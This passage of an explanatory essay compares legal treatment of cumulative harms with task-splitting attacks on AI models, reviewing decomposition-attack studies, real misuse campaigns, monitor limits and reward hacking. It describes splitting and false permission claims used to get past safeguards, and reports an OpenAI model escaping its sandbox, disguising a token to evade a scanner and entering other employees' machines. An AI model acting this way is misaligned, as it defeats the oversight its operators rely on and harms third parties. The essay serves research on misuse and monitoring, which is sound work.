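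Suppose an employee has 300 days to file a complaint about a manager who insulted her once a fortnight for two years. If she files 100 days after the last insult, the court can consider all fifty or so. If she files on day 301, she loses her case. If the manager also refused her a promotion 400 days before she filed, she can no longer claim for that, but she can mention it as background. Four justices would have counted only the insults within the 300 days, which would have spared employers from answering for remarks that nobody can properly remember.

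Older acts count only if they belong to the same hostile environment as the recent one. A remark from years ago may not count if it has nothing to do with the later ones, or if the employer dealt with the problem in between. But the law does not require a plan or even a single culprit. Remarks by several colleagues who have never discussed the matter can count together because the same person has to put up with them at work. Judges consider how often the acts occurred, how serious they were, and whether they interfered with the victim's work. They do not have to identify the remark that made the workplace hostile, so they avoid the search for a trigger, over which Kagan and Nefsky disagreed.

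This device needs a history of the incidents, often drawn from the victim's own notes and memories, and someone with the time to weigh it. A court usually hears the case after much of the harm has happened. The law may also treat people unfairly when they persist for a good reason, since a debt collector's third letter or a reporter's fifth call can feel like persecution to the recipient. The English Act excuses a course of conduct that was reasonable in the circumstances, but judges must decide what was reasonable. In the American cases the employer pays, sometimes for remarks it didn't know about but should have.

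### Judging the whole project

A planning authority has to act before the damage occurs and often has to deal with several people at once. A 1985 European directive required an environmental assessment before a country approved any project likely to have significant effects on the environment. For many kinds of project, countries could set thresholds below which developers did not need an assessment. Ireland set them by area, at 70 hectares for new forests, 50 for peat extraction and 100 for land reclamation.

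In the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the Commission, which enforces European law, objected that developers could avoid an assessment by splitting a project into parts below the threshold. Ireland already had a rule for forests that added to each application any adjacent land the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. The rule would catch a landowner who planted 60 hectares next to the 60 he had planted the year before, but not three neighbours who planted 60 hectares each. In theory, a group of developers could have covered an entire conservation area that way.

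The Commission gave examples of work that had gone ahead without an assessment. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare with unusual wildlife and many archaeological remains, a survey found 59 recent clearances covering 256 hectares, an average of just over four hectares each. None had required an assessment. Ireland answered that 256 hectares was an insignificant part of the Burren's 30,000. At Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, a peat company began work in 1994 on an area below the threshold. By the time someone asked in 1996 whether it needed an assessment, the work had spread over more than 50 hectares.

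Ireland also argued that the Commission had not proved that anyone had abused the thresholds. The Court replied that the Commission did not have to, because the fault lay in the wording of the Irish law and the directive was meant to prevent damage before it occurred. A threshold that in practice exempts all projects of some type is lawful only if those projects, taken together, are unlikely to have significant effects. Ireland failed this test for forests, land reclamation and peat. No peat project in the country had ever undergone an assessment, even though machines had greatly increased the amount that small producers could extract.

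The test is attractive because it applies to the rule, not to the people who might evade it. A regulator can ask what would happen if everyone did all that the threshold permits, without waiting for someone to exploit it or guessing at motives. The three neighbours' forests affect the same streams whether or not the neighbours planned them together.

To apply the test, the authority has to know what other people are doing nearby and how the effects combine. It also has to decide what counts as a project, and here the Commission lost part of its case. Sheep had badly damaged the soil in the west of Ireland, but the Court found that the Commission had not shown that sheep farming as practised there was a project. Groups of farmers shared much of the grazing land, and Ireland thought it absurd that one of them should need permission whenever he wanted more sheep. The harm came from a gradual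 increase in the farming everybody was already doing, and at no point would anyone naturally have applied for approval.

This approach is most likely to be unfair to people with small plots. Ireland warned that the cost of an assessment would stop farmers from cutting peat for their own use. An authority that adds up everyone's work can also make the last applicant pay for a study of damage caused mostly by his neighbours. The judgment allowed gentler solutions than assessing every plot, such as setting lower thresholds for sensitive places.

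### Where the project ends

An authority that looks beyond a single application needs a limit on what else it considers. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act of 1970 requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of a project before they approve it. ELR's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* (2025) summarises a dispute over how much such a study must cover. The Surface Transportation Board, which regulates railways, had approved a new 88-mile line in the Uinta Basin, an oil-producing area of Utah. An appeals court held that the Board should also have studied the effects of additional drilling at one end and oil refining at the other.

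The U.S. Supreme Court (2025) disagreed 8–0, holding that the Act did not require the Board to consider projects "separate in time or place" from the railway. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who wrote the main opinion, noted that these projects were outside the Board's authority and that other parties would have to start them, as SCOTUSblog reported. He also complained that lengthy environmental reviews had made building more expensive and stopped some projects. Kranz and Perls (2025), in *The Future of NEPA and Federal Permitting After Eagle County*, note that the decision also requires courts to show agencies substantial deference when reviewing these studies. In practice, the agency therefore largely decides where a project ends.

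The American and European judges considered different questions. The European judges considered whether many similar projects could avoid any assessment because each was small. The American judges decided whether the railway's assessment, which everyone agreed was needed, should also cover other people's oil wells and refineries. Their decision does not permit a developer to split one railway into ten short ones to avoid assessment.

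It still leaves a gap, because the wells, the railway and the refinery may each need approval from a different body. If each body studies only its own part, together they can approve the whole chain without anyone considering its total effect. This is line 3 of the argument, with permits as the steps. The usual defence is that a wider study would have been no use to the Board, since it does not license oil wells and could not have stopped one. The Irish authorities, by contrast, could act on the total once they knew it, because they could require an assessment from every forester who applied.

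## Splitting a harmful task among requests to AI models

Separate authorities can unintentionally approve a harmful project when each approves only part of it. People who misuse AI models create the same problem on purpose by dividing a harmful task into requests that each look acceptable. This *task-splitting*, known in the technical literature as a decomposition attack, works because a model deciding whether to help usually sees only the current conversation.

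*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of fraudsters who used language models to apply for remote jobs under false identities. A model would probably refuse to help with the fraud as a whole, but the fraudsters asked for cover letters and answers to interview questions, as honest applicants do.

Every request in that example is innocuous. Many other harmful tasks include a part that a well-guarded model will refuse, so the misuser has to take that part somewhere else.

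### Why two models can do what neither does alone

David Glukhov and colleagues made the theoretical point that no system of refusals can guarantee safety, because some harmful tasks consist entirely of harmless ones that a single guarded model will do. In *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024) credit them with this point and extend it to tasks with a harmful part, showing how a misuser can complete these with the help of a second model. Later experiments on task-splitting build on theirs.

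Developers train the most capable models to refuse harmful requests. Weaker models that anyone can download have less of this training, and users can remove it. A harmful task often has a hard part that is harmless and an easy part that is harmful. A user can have the capable model do the hard part, since that request is harmless, and then have the weak model do the easy part and combine the results.

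In one experiment, Jones and colleagues tested whether AI models could write a working program with a deliberate security flaw. They used 100 programming exercises with three possible flaws each, and GPT-4 judged whether the finished code worked and contained the flaw. Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, scored 0% alone because it refused. Llama 2 70B, a downloadable model from Meta, scored 2% alone, mainly because it lacked the skill. When Opus wrote the program without the flaw and Llama added it, they succeeded in 43% of cases.

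When Jones and colleagues divided the task the same way but gave both parts to one model, Opus still scored 0% and Llama rose only to about 3%. Splitting alone achieved almost nothing, so the gain came from using a second model. The plan still contained a step that any sensible list of forbidden steps would include, but the misuser carried it out on his own computer, where Anthropic had no checker, and sent Anthropic's model only a programming exercise.

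The weak model has to be good enough to use the stronger model's help. Llama 2 13B, a smaller version, reached only 4% with Opus. Mistral 7B reached 50% with Opus, up from 24% alone. Success generally rose as either model improved. The exercises were artificial, and GPT-4 may have misjudged some of the code, but grading errors are unlikely to explain a jump from 3% to 43%.

### Fifty questions

Brown and colleagues wanted to measure how much a capable model adds to what a misuser could do without it. They call this *misuse uplift* and define it as

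Δ(T) = r_attack(T) − r_weak(T),

where r_attack is the share of the harmful tasks T that the misuser completes with the capable model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes when asked directly. Existing tests could not measure this well. Weak models could already do many of the tasks, and capable models did not refuse many of the others. Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, for example, answered more than 99.9% of the questions in WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge.

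The researchers therefore had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rewrite WMDP's biology questions into more dangerous ones, producing 4,800 candidates. They kept the 4,042 on which several capable models agreed about the answer, then the 1,227 of those that Claude Sonnet refused, and then the 50 that weak models got wrong in at least four of five runs. An appendix instead reports 7,500 candidates in three rounds, with 57 survivors, seven of which were removed for being too similar to others. By either account, about 1% or less of the candidates survived.

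The 50 questions suit the purpose, but they can't be used to estimate how common such tasks are, because the filters selected only cases in which splitting could help. The answer key is also based on agreement among models, and no biologist had to confirm it.

A small downloadable model, Qwen2.5-7B, then split each question, sent the capable model at most twelve requests per question, and combined the answers. Brown and colleagues compared this with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to stop a model from refusing. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly. The last column is for an improved version of splitting, in which the small model had extra training.

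| Capable model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 50.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.7 | 46.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 67.3 | 65.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 56.7 | 68.8 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 70.7 | 74.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 88.7 | 82.0 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 86.1 | 81.2 |

Splitting had its clearest advantage over jailbreaks with GPT-5, which refused almost every question when asked directly but answered 48.3% of the partial questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3-mini answered most questions even when asked directly, and jailbreaks worked better on them than splitting did. Splitting lowered the score on the original WMDP questions, which a capable model will answer when asked directly.

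In a separate set of 15 cybersecurity questions, splitting helped less, partly because the models refused fewer of them in the first place.

### What a score of 50% means

The rise from 1.3% to 50.6% exaggerates the gain. Each published example has four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25%. GPT-5 scored far below that because refusals count as wrong answers. A misuser who was refused could still guess or ask their weak model.

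Qwen2.5-7B scored between 28% and 33% when it split the questions, answered the parts and combined them without help. With GPT-5's help, the score rose by roughly 20 points to 50.6%. Part of each score may come from lucky guesses. A misuser who knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest scores k + (1 − k)/4 on average, so 50.6% corresponds to knowing about 34% of the answers, compared with 3% to 11% for Qwen alone. The gain is still large, but with only 50 questions, another set of the same size could easily have given a result seven points higher or lower.

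The benefit of splitting also depends on how good the misuser's own model is, because splitting helps only while the guarded models can do something that the unguarded ones cannot. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with larger downloadable models, using a simpler form of splitting. Qwen2.5-72B answered 68% of the questions directly and 78% with GPT-5's help. Qwen3-235B answered 73% directly, and GPT-5 added nothing, although Gemini 2.5 Pro added 12 points. A Qwen3 model had helped to set the answer key, which may have inflated the 73%. Even so, GPT-5's refusals do little to hold back a person who can run such a model himself, at least on these questions.

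Brown and colleagues reply that a guarded service may still offer better tools or much faster computers to a misuser who has an equally capable model at home. That is plausible for long projects, but their test used short questions and did not measure this advantage.

### Recognising the parts, or the person

A filter that checks each request might still detect something odd about the parts. The researchers tested whether Llama Guard 3, a Meta model that classifies prompts as safe or unsafe, could tell parts of the 50 refused questions from parts of ordinary WMDP questions.

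They scored the filter by *AUC* ("area under the curve"), the probability that it rates a randomly chosen harmful prompt as more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmless one. A filter that ranks prompts at random has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks them correctly has an AUC of 1. Llama Guard scored 0.71 on jailbreaks but only 0.60 on the parts of split questions. After training on a fifth of the prompts, it reached 0.89 and 0.76.

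The test was demanding because both kinds of prompt came from questions about hazardous biology. Llama Guard would surely have done better at distinguishing these prompts from requests for recipes, but that ability would be little help to honest biologists, who ask questions much like the misuser's and would face most of the false blocks.

Brown and colleagues then judged users instead of prompts. Their cumulative defence keeps up to 30 of each user's most suspicious prompts and shows them together to a model that decides whether the user is harmful. In the tests, each user's history contained 10 to 400 prompts. A record of earlier requests helps most when the judge can work out how they fit together. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B as the judge, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with Llama Guard, a much smaller, specially trained model.

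Which prompts are kept also matters. A record of only the latest requests would lose the harmful ones once a misuser had made enough harmless requests in between. Keeping the most suspicious requests avoids this if the harmful parts look at least slightly more suspicious than the misuser's other requests. The two random numbers that together revealed a salary would not meet this condition.

Detection was still seriously unreliable when harmful requests were rare. Brown and colleagues set the detectors to catch 90% of the harmful cases and counted how many of the flagged cases were actually harmful.

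| Harmful share of requests | Correct flags, judging each prompt | Correct flags, judging the user's record |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | about 0% | 17.4% |

The record remained effective as harmful requests became rarer, while the single-prompt check became useless. But even with the record, more than 80% of flags were wrong. The defence refuses all further requests from a flagged user, so at these rates it would shut out between four and seven honest users for every misuser it caught. The ratio would be worse for a company with a smaller share of misusers among its customers than in the test. Mistaken flags would do less harm if they led only to a closer look, as banks' cash reports do. The defence also depends on the company being able to link a misuser's requests to one account.

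### Agents that carry out the parts

Answering a question correctly does not by itself cause harm. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested agents that can take actions. Its benchmark, DecompBench, contains 253 harmful tasks in a simulated workplace with databases, a code store, a chat system and shared files. The tasks cover eight kinds of harm, including data theft, financial crime and tampering with audit records.

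The researchers designed the tasks to be split. They wrote 101 outlines by hand, each a diagram of steps in which later steps use the results of earlier ones, and a program filled in the details. GPT-4o then split each finished task into three to nine parts, six on average. The agent received the parts one at a time and had no memory of the earlier ones, but its changes to the workplace remained. The results accumulated in the workplace's files and databases, so no weak model had to combine the answers.

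In the table, an agent "refused" a task if it declined the whole request or any of the parts. It "completed" a task only if it met every condition for the harmful result. All figures are percentages of the 253 tasks.

| Agent's model | Refused, whole | Refused, split | Completed, whole | Completed, split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
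| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.9 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Most of the agents' failures on split tasks were mistakes in carrying them out. Refusals caused between 3% and 32% of the failures, depending on the model. Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the whole tasks to a small Llama model whose refusals had been removed. It attempted all of them and completed none, so the tasks were too hard for a misuser with only a model of that size.

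GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than their makers' smaller models, but only part of this difference is progress in safety. Additional refusals account for about half of the gap between Sol and GPT-5-mini, and only a third of the gap between Opus 5 and Haiku 4.5. The rest comes from errors, which Kothamasu and colleagues attribute to overthinking and which a later version might not make. They also ran each of the larger models only once.

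These results are better evidence for line 3 of the argument than the biology questions are, because three separate filter models judged about 97% of the 1,522 parts harmless. But if alarms on different parts were independent, about 17% of six-part tasks would set off at least one alarm. A company could stop those tasks entirely after the first alarm, provided it could tell which parts belonged together.

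The experiment also combined splitting with disguise, because GPT-4o had instructions to make the parts look routine. A checker that could inspect every file might have recognised some of them as harmful, but the agents could neither do that nor remember what they had just done. A monitor that read the whole sequence would have had more information.

*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) kept each attempt within a continuing conversation, so the agent could refer back to earlier requests. Its testing program, STING, invents a harmless-sounding identity for the user, divides the task into phases, and tries again when the agent refuses. The paper applied STING to 44 harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark, each in four wordings, for a total of 176 scenarios.

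AgentHarm scores an agent out of 100 for how much of a harmful task it carries out. Compared with a single direct request, STING raised the score from 35.1 to 72.7 for Qwen3-Next and from 31.2 to 61.8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. The score rose from 16.0 to 32.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 24.3 to 34.1 for GPT-5.1, and from 45.9 to 50.9 for Gemini 3 Flash.

These increases do not measure the effect of splitting alone. STING also used false claims about who was asking, and Talokar and colleagues took the best result from as many as ten plans but tried the direct request only once. If each plan has a 10% chance of success, trying ten independent plans raises the chance that at least one succeeds to 65%.

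The researchers measure this persistence by adding up Dis(s), the probability that one of the first s plans gets an agent through every phase, from s = 1 to s = 10. An agent that always completes every phase on the first plan scores 10, one that never does scores 0, and one that does so late scores less than one that does so early. Within ten plans, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed every phase in 26% of scenarios that did not name the tools to use and 32% of those that did. For Qwen3-Next the figures were 83% and 87%.

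Talokar and colleagues then tested three defences on Qwen3-Next, using five plans per scenario. In English, a Meta filter that examined each of the user's messages lowered the harmful score by only 3.8%. OpenAI's moderation tool, which also examined the agent's replies, lowered it by 12.5%. A general safety instruction to the agent lowered it by 38.9%, but also lowered the agent's score on harmless tasks by 5.7%. The agent could draw on the conversation, so it was better placed than the filters to notice what the requests were meant to achieve.

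### What real misusers did

These experiments show that splitting can work. In the reported cases, misusers seem to have relied at least as much on lying.

In January 2025, a man blew up a vehicle outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Brown and colleagues cite press reports that he had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. They treat this as an example of a harmful task split into harmless parts. But people planning almost anything ask one question at a time, so his questions are not evidence that he split the task to avoid a refusal. He could also have found much of this information with a search engine.

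Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a more elaborate case. In September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code to break into computer networks. It calls the group GTG-1002 and believes it was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and succeeded in a handful of cases. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, at times making several requests a second. Human operators chose the targets and approved the main stages, such as the move from looking for weaknesses to exploiting them.

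The group's software split each attack into small technical jobs and gave them to separate Claude agents. Anthropic says that each job looked legitimate on its own and the agents did not know the wider purpose. But it also says that "the key was role-play". The operators claimed to work for genuine security firms and told Claude it was helping test their clients' defences.

The attack, as Anthropic describes it, needed both splitting and the lie, because splitting alone could not make every step look harmless. Trying stolen passwords on somebody's network is harmful however small the job, unless the owner has agreed to it, and Claude could not check whether the owner had. Splitting made the lie easier to believe, because no agent saw enough of the attack to doubt it. The case therefore only partly supports line 3. It is better evidence that a single-step rule can miss harmful steps when the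 harm depends on permission.

Anthropic reports that it eventually detected the attack from the group's sustained activity, then spent ten days tracing the operation and banning accounts as it found them. Claude had also hindered the group by exaggerating its findings and inventing some of them, including passwords that did not work.

In August 2026, Cisco Talos, the security research group of the technology company Cisco, published findings from hackers' AI chat logs. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026), the hackers had accidentally exposed the logs online. The logs came from computers running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. They give a rare view of what misusers type, although hackers who expose their logs may not be typical.

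Talos found that hackers had got past AI safeguards by spreading risky work over several sessions and files, the method featured in the headline of Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Bypass AI Safety Controls by Splitting Malicious Tasks Across Multiple Sessions*. Talos also lists simpler methods, such as claiming to own the target or to be taking part in an authorised security competition. IT Brew's *What’s the answer when LLMs aid cyber adversaries?* quotes the Talos researchers as saying that "most of the time" a hacker simply claimed permission and the model complied. Some hackers stored such a claim where the model would read it at the start of every session.

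In one case, a model first described a bulk-mailing operation as close to phishing, but changed its assessment when the operator claimed, without evidence, that the recipients were his own users. Remembering the operator's earlier requests might not have helped the model, because it had already recognised the danger and needed a way to check the claim.

The clearest case of splitting in Infosecurity Magazine's account is Hephaestus, an attack toolkit that the firm Oasis Security analysed. It divided the work among more than a dozen agents with different roles, so that no agent had the full objective and no single job resembled a complete attack. In another case, closer to a gradual build-up, an inexperienced hacker used a model to develop software for flooding websites with traffic, and eventually controlled nearly 2,000 Android televisions. The model objected only after it had supplied the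 basic functions.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers a wider range of operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They fall into seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) mentions links to China, Russia, Iran and Yemen. The operations should not all be counted as task-splitting, because a person can also misuse a model by lying to it, jailbreaking it, or asking for something it fails to recognise as harmful.

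A misuser can also switch to another model when one refuses. Talos found an operator who abandoned one model partway through an operation and finished the work with another that had no safeguards.

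## AI agents whose own plans pass step-by-step checks

An agent can put together a harmful sequence of steps even when nobody intends harm. This can happen when a user sets an ordinary task, something blocks the obvious way to finish it, and the agent tries other ways until one works. A checker that reviews one step at a time may allow every step in that sequence.

### OpenAI's long-running model

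In July 2026 OpenAI reported two such cases when it explained why it had paused internal access to a model that could work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a geometry conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

In the first case, an internal test, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and found a significant improvement. It had been told to post results only to Slack, a workplace chat system, but the contest's instructions asked entrants to submit them on GitHub, a public site for code. The model was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to block outside access. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox and then submitted its result publicly. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six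 later record-breaking entries cited it.

In the second case, the model noticed that other systems had privately submitted successful solutions to the problem it was working on. It tried to fetch them from the evaluation's servers, but a scanner detected an access token and blocked the attempt. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it, and wrote in its comments to the user that this was the purpose.

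Neither case is a clean example of line 3, because any sensible list forbids both breaking out of a sandbox and using a token to read other people's private work. The scanner failed to recognise a forbidden step, so by the test in the first section the model relied on disguise. The cases are better evidence of how planners respond when a rule blocks one route. The model searched for another route to the same end, though nobody had asked it to do anything harmful.

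Besides warning about checks on single actions, OpenAI concluded that a persistent model can learn what an approval system misses. It turned the incidents into new tests. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better, because it had found that its models tended to lose track of them during long tasks. The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

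Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged all the actions they missed to be of low severity. In one, the model logged into other machines belonging to its user and tried to enter some belonging to other employees, for no good reason. In another, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, and that did no damage only because it timed out.

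OpenAI published no counts, and it designed the safeguards after seeing failures of this kind, so the replay is weak evidence about failures nobody has seen yet. The company also reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

### Risky sequences without an attacker

*HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well AI models can spot trouble of this kind. It contains 596 *action sequences*, which are ordered records of everything an agent does in one task, averaging 24 steps each. In all of them, the user's request is harmless, the tools work as described, and nobody is trying to mislead the agent. Even so, 430 of the sequences go wrong in ways that could have serious or irreversible consequences. For example, an agent rescheduling a meeting might fail to confirm the recipient and send private notes to the wrong person.

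The researchers generated most of the risky sequences by introducing faults at one to three points in safe ones. They reconstructed another 60 sequences, half of them risky, from patterns found in audits of office agents. Three people reviewed each generated candidate, and the researchers kept only those that all three accepted. This makes the labels more reliable but removes borderline cases, so real sequences may be harder to judge.

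The main score averages two *F1 scores*, one for safe sequences and one for unsafe ones. An F1 score is high only if a judge finds most members of a class and rarely puts anything else in it. On the 536 generated sequences, the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 80.3 out of 100, compared with 91.0 for trained people. When judges also had to locate the faulty steps to within three steps and name the exact type of each fault, no model reached 38, while people scored 73.2. Giving models more time to reason did not reliably help.

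A monitor meant to prevent harm must detect a risky sequence before it ends. Wang and colleagues therefore cut off 400 risky sequences just after the first risky step and mixed them with 400 beginnings of safe sequences. GPT-5.5 had the best score, 64.4. Its published accuracy and F1 scores imply that it caught about 45% of the risky beginnings and wrongly flagged 13% of the safe ones.

*HINTBench* does not test line 3 directly, because every risky sequence contains at least one step that the researchers labelled a violation. But a checker often can't detect the violation from that step alone. For example, an agent that tells its user "the email has been sent" is wrong only if the email tool has just returned an error. A single-step rule with no record of the error would pass the message, so checkers need some memory of earlier steps even to catch honest mistakes.

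### The nearest plan that the rules still allow

The strong claim in the first section was that a capable enough planner can find a harmful plan that passes the rules, whatever the rules are. The best-known argument for a similar claim comes from the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article in the online reference work Arbital, presents it through a story about an AI whose goal is to make people happy.

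At first the AI tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. As it becomes more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. The programmers subtract 100 points from the score of any outcome in which it does this, so it plans to give them cocaine instead. They penalise every prohibited drug, and it considers inventing a new drug. When they forbid it to administer drugs of any kind, it considers building a separate machine to administer them, then paying people to do it, and then running an advertising campaign for heroin. After a patch, the AI may return to harmless work, so the problem seems solved until the AI becomes capable enough to consider new options.

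Each patch adds a penalty Pᵢ to the AI's scoring rule Uᵢ, giving the new rule Uᵢ₊₁ = Uᵢ + Pᵢ. Once the AI can consider more plans, the one that scores highest under the new rule is likely to avoid the penalty only narrowly.

Arbital lists three conditions for this to happen.

1. The AI chooses plans by their consequences, or searches in some other way that tends to turn up a similar plan when one is blocked.
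2. The setting is too rich for anyone to be sure of having described every similar plan.
3. The AI has no exact definition of what its designers value.

The first section covered the first two conditions and gave noughts and crosses as a setting too simple for the problem to arise. Chess illustrates the third. People cannot list all the good moves, but a chess program has an exact definition of winning, so its programmers do not have to forbid bad moves one by one. If an AI had an equally exact definition of what people value, its programmers could cover every case by telling it to make people happy but not in worthless ways. Yudkowsky expects human values to be far too complicated to convey through a list of forbidden examples.

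All three conditions seem to hold for a capable office agent, and the scanner incident followed the same pattern. But the argument doesn't justify "always", because it shows only that a similar harmful plan is likely to exist, and it depends on the AI becoming more capable between patches. Yudkowsky himself advises allowing only approved kinds of plan instead of forbidding bad ones. This is safer, but like any stricter rule it also prevents some useful work.

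One reply is that the AI could treat each ban as an example of what its programmers dislike. An AI that understood a ban on heroin this way would avoid cocaine without a second ban. It would also have to allow for how much its programmers had left out, which people tend to underestimate.

In the comments on the article, Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, accepted most of the reasoning but thought it showed only that nobody should build an AI that maximises an explicit goal minus a list of exceptions. He expected sensible developers to avoid such designs, which he considered hopeless for many other reasons. One alternative is an agent that does what its overseer would approve of. Yudkowsky answered that he would bet that approval-based agents would also turn out to maximise something once anyone worked out the details.

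### Overseers who judge consequences

No one can list every harmful plan in advance, but an overseer might recognise one on seeing it, and other AI models could help.

In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike describes work in which a language model critiqued a summary, and researchers could show the critiques to human judges. He adds that nobody really knows how well such methods work. John Wentworth is more sceptical, and in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* he guesses that his main disagreement with Christiano is over whether checking solutions is generally easy.

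Whether a judge can recognize a dangerous plan probably depends on the plan. Anyone who sees both steps of the payroll leak can tell what is wrong, even if they would never have thought to forbid the combination. A long plan inside a firm's computer systems is harder to judge, because the judge has to predict how the programs and employees will react to it. A judge can check a summary against the original text, but has nothing similar to check a plan against until the plan has run.

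A harmful plan can get past a list of prohibitions if the list doesn't mention it, but it gets past an overseer only if the overseer mistakes it for a good plan. Such plans should be rarer if the overseer understands the work. Even so, a planner that searches for plans the overseer will approve will tend to find them if they exist.

### Whether long plans expose themselves

Another objection to the strong claim is that long plans give a monitor many chances to notice something. Suppose the monitor has a 1% chance of flagging each step of a harmful plan, independently of the other steps. Its chance of flagging at least one step is about 63% over 100 steps (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) and 95% over 300. Dividing the plan into more steps would then make the planner more likely to get caught.

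The calculation leaves out false alarms on honest jobs. If the plan's steps look exactly like honest ones, the monitor will flag honest steps just as often, and 63% of honest jobs of the same length will also set off an alarm. The guards then couldn't use an alarm to distinguish a harmful job from an honest one. If the monitor flags only 0.1% of honest steps, about 10% of honest 100-step jobs will set off an alarm. The objection therefore works only when the harmful steps look at least slightly more suspicious than honest ones.

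It also relies on the steps being independent. The next table shows the chance that the monitor flags a plan at least once. In every column, it flags 1% of harmful steps on average, but the flags are spread differently across plans. In the second column, half of the plans are in a blind spot where the monitor never flags anything, and it flags 2% of the steps in the rest. In the third, nine plans in ten are in the blind spot, and it flags 10% of the steps in the others.

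| Steps in the plan | No blind spot | Half of plans in a blind spot | Nine in ten in a blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% | 10% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 50% | 10% |

A monitor that checks each step will almost certainly flag a long enough plan, unless the plan falls in the monitor's blind spot. Extra steps therefore soon stop raising the detection rate, which can't exceed the share of plans outside the blind spot.

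The same monitor judges every step of a plan by the same rules, so a gap in those rules often affects several steps. If the rules have no category for putting pay data in a shared folder, the monitor will pass such a step every time.

Agents also do not choose their plans at random, so a monitor that would catch 90% of randomly chosen plans may miss the one an agent settles on after several blocked attempts. Training an AI against a weak monitor can likewise favor plans that the monitor misses. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) compares such training to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria behind.

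A second monitor helps if it catches dangerous plans that the first one misses. If each monitor misses half of these plans, and their misses are independent, only a quarter escape both. Two language models with similar training may miss the same plans, which is a reason to combine different kinds of check. OpenAI does this in the later system described in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026).

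The objection still partly holds for today's agents. OpenAI's model wrote plainly in its comments that it was bypassing the scanner, so any monitor that read them had a good chance of catching it. An agent that hid its reasons would be harder to catch.

### Removing the reward for multi-step schemes

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose changing the planner instead of the monitor. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), addresses *reward hacking*, in which an AI gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want. They call a hack multi-step when the reward requires at least two steps and none of them is enough alone. Such hacks closely resemble the plans described earlier whose pieces are useless on their own.

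Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such schemes because it gives early steps credit for later rewards. Leaving aside the usual discount for distant rewards, it trains an agent to choose the action aₜ that maximises

rₜ + the expected sum of all later rewards,

where rₜ is the immediate reward. Under MONA the agent instead learns to maximise

rₜ + Aₜ,

where Aₜ is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to. If an agent's first step only makes a later reward easier to get, that reward no longer reinforces the step. The agent learns to take it only if the overseer thinks it is a good idea. The overseer does not have to detect the scheme, provided the first step looks less useful than an honest alternative.

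The researchers tested MONA in three settings. In the first, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A language model graded the tests for correctness but was not asked to check how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, agents learned to write correct but very easy tests. Filan's (2025) interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's lead authors, includes an example in which the only test gives the program an empty list and expects zero, so code that always returns zero will pass. Agents trained this way earned high rewards, but their code did badly on proper tests the researchers had held back. MONA agents earned lower rewards but wrote better code.

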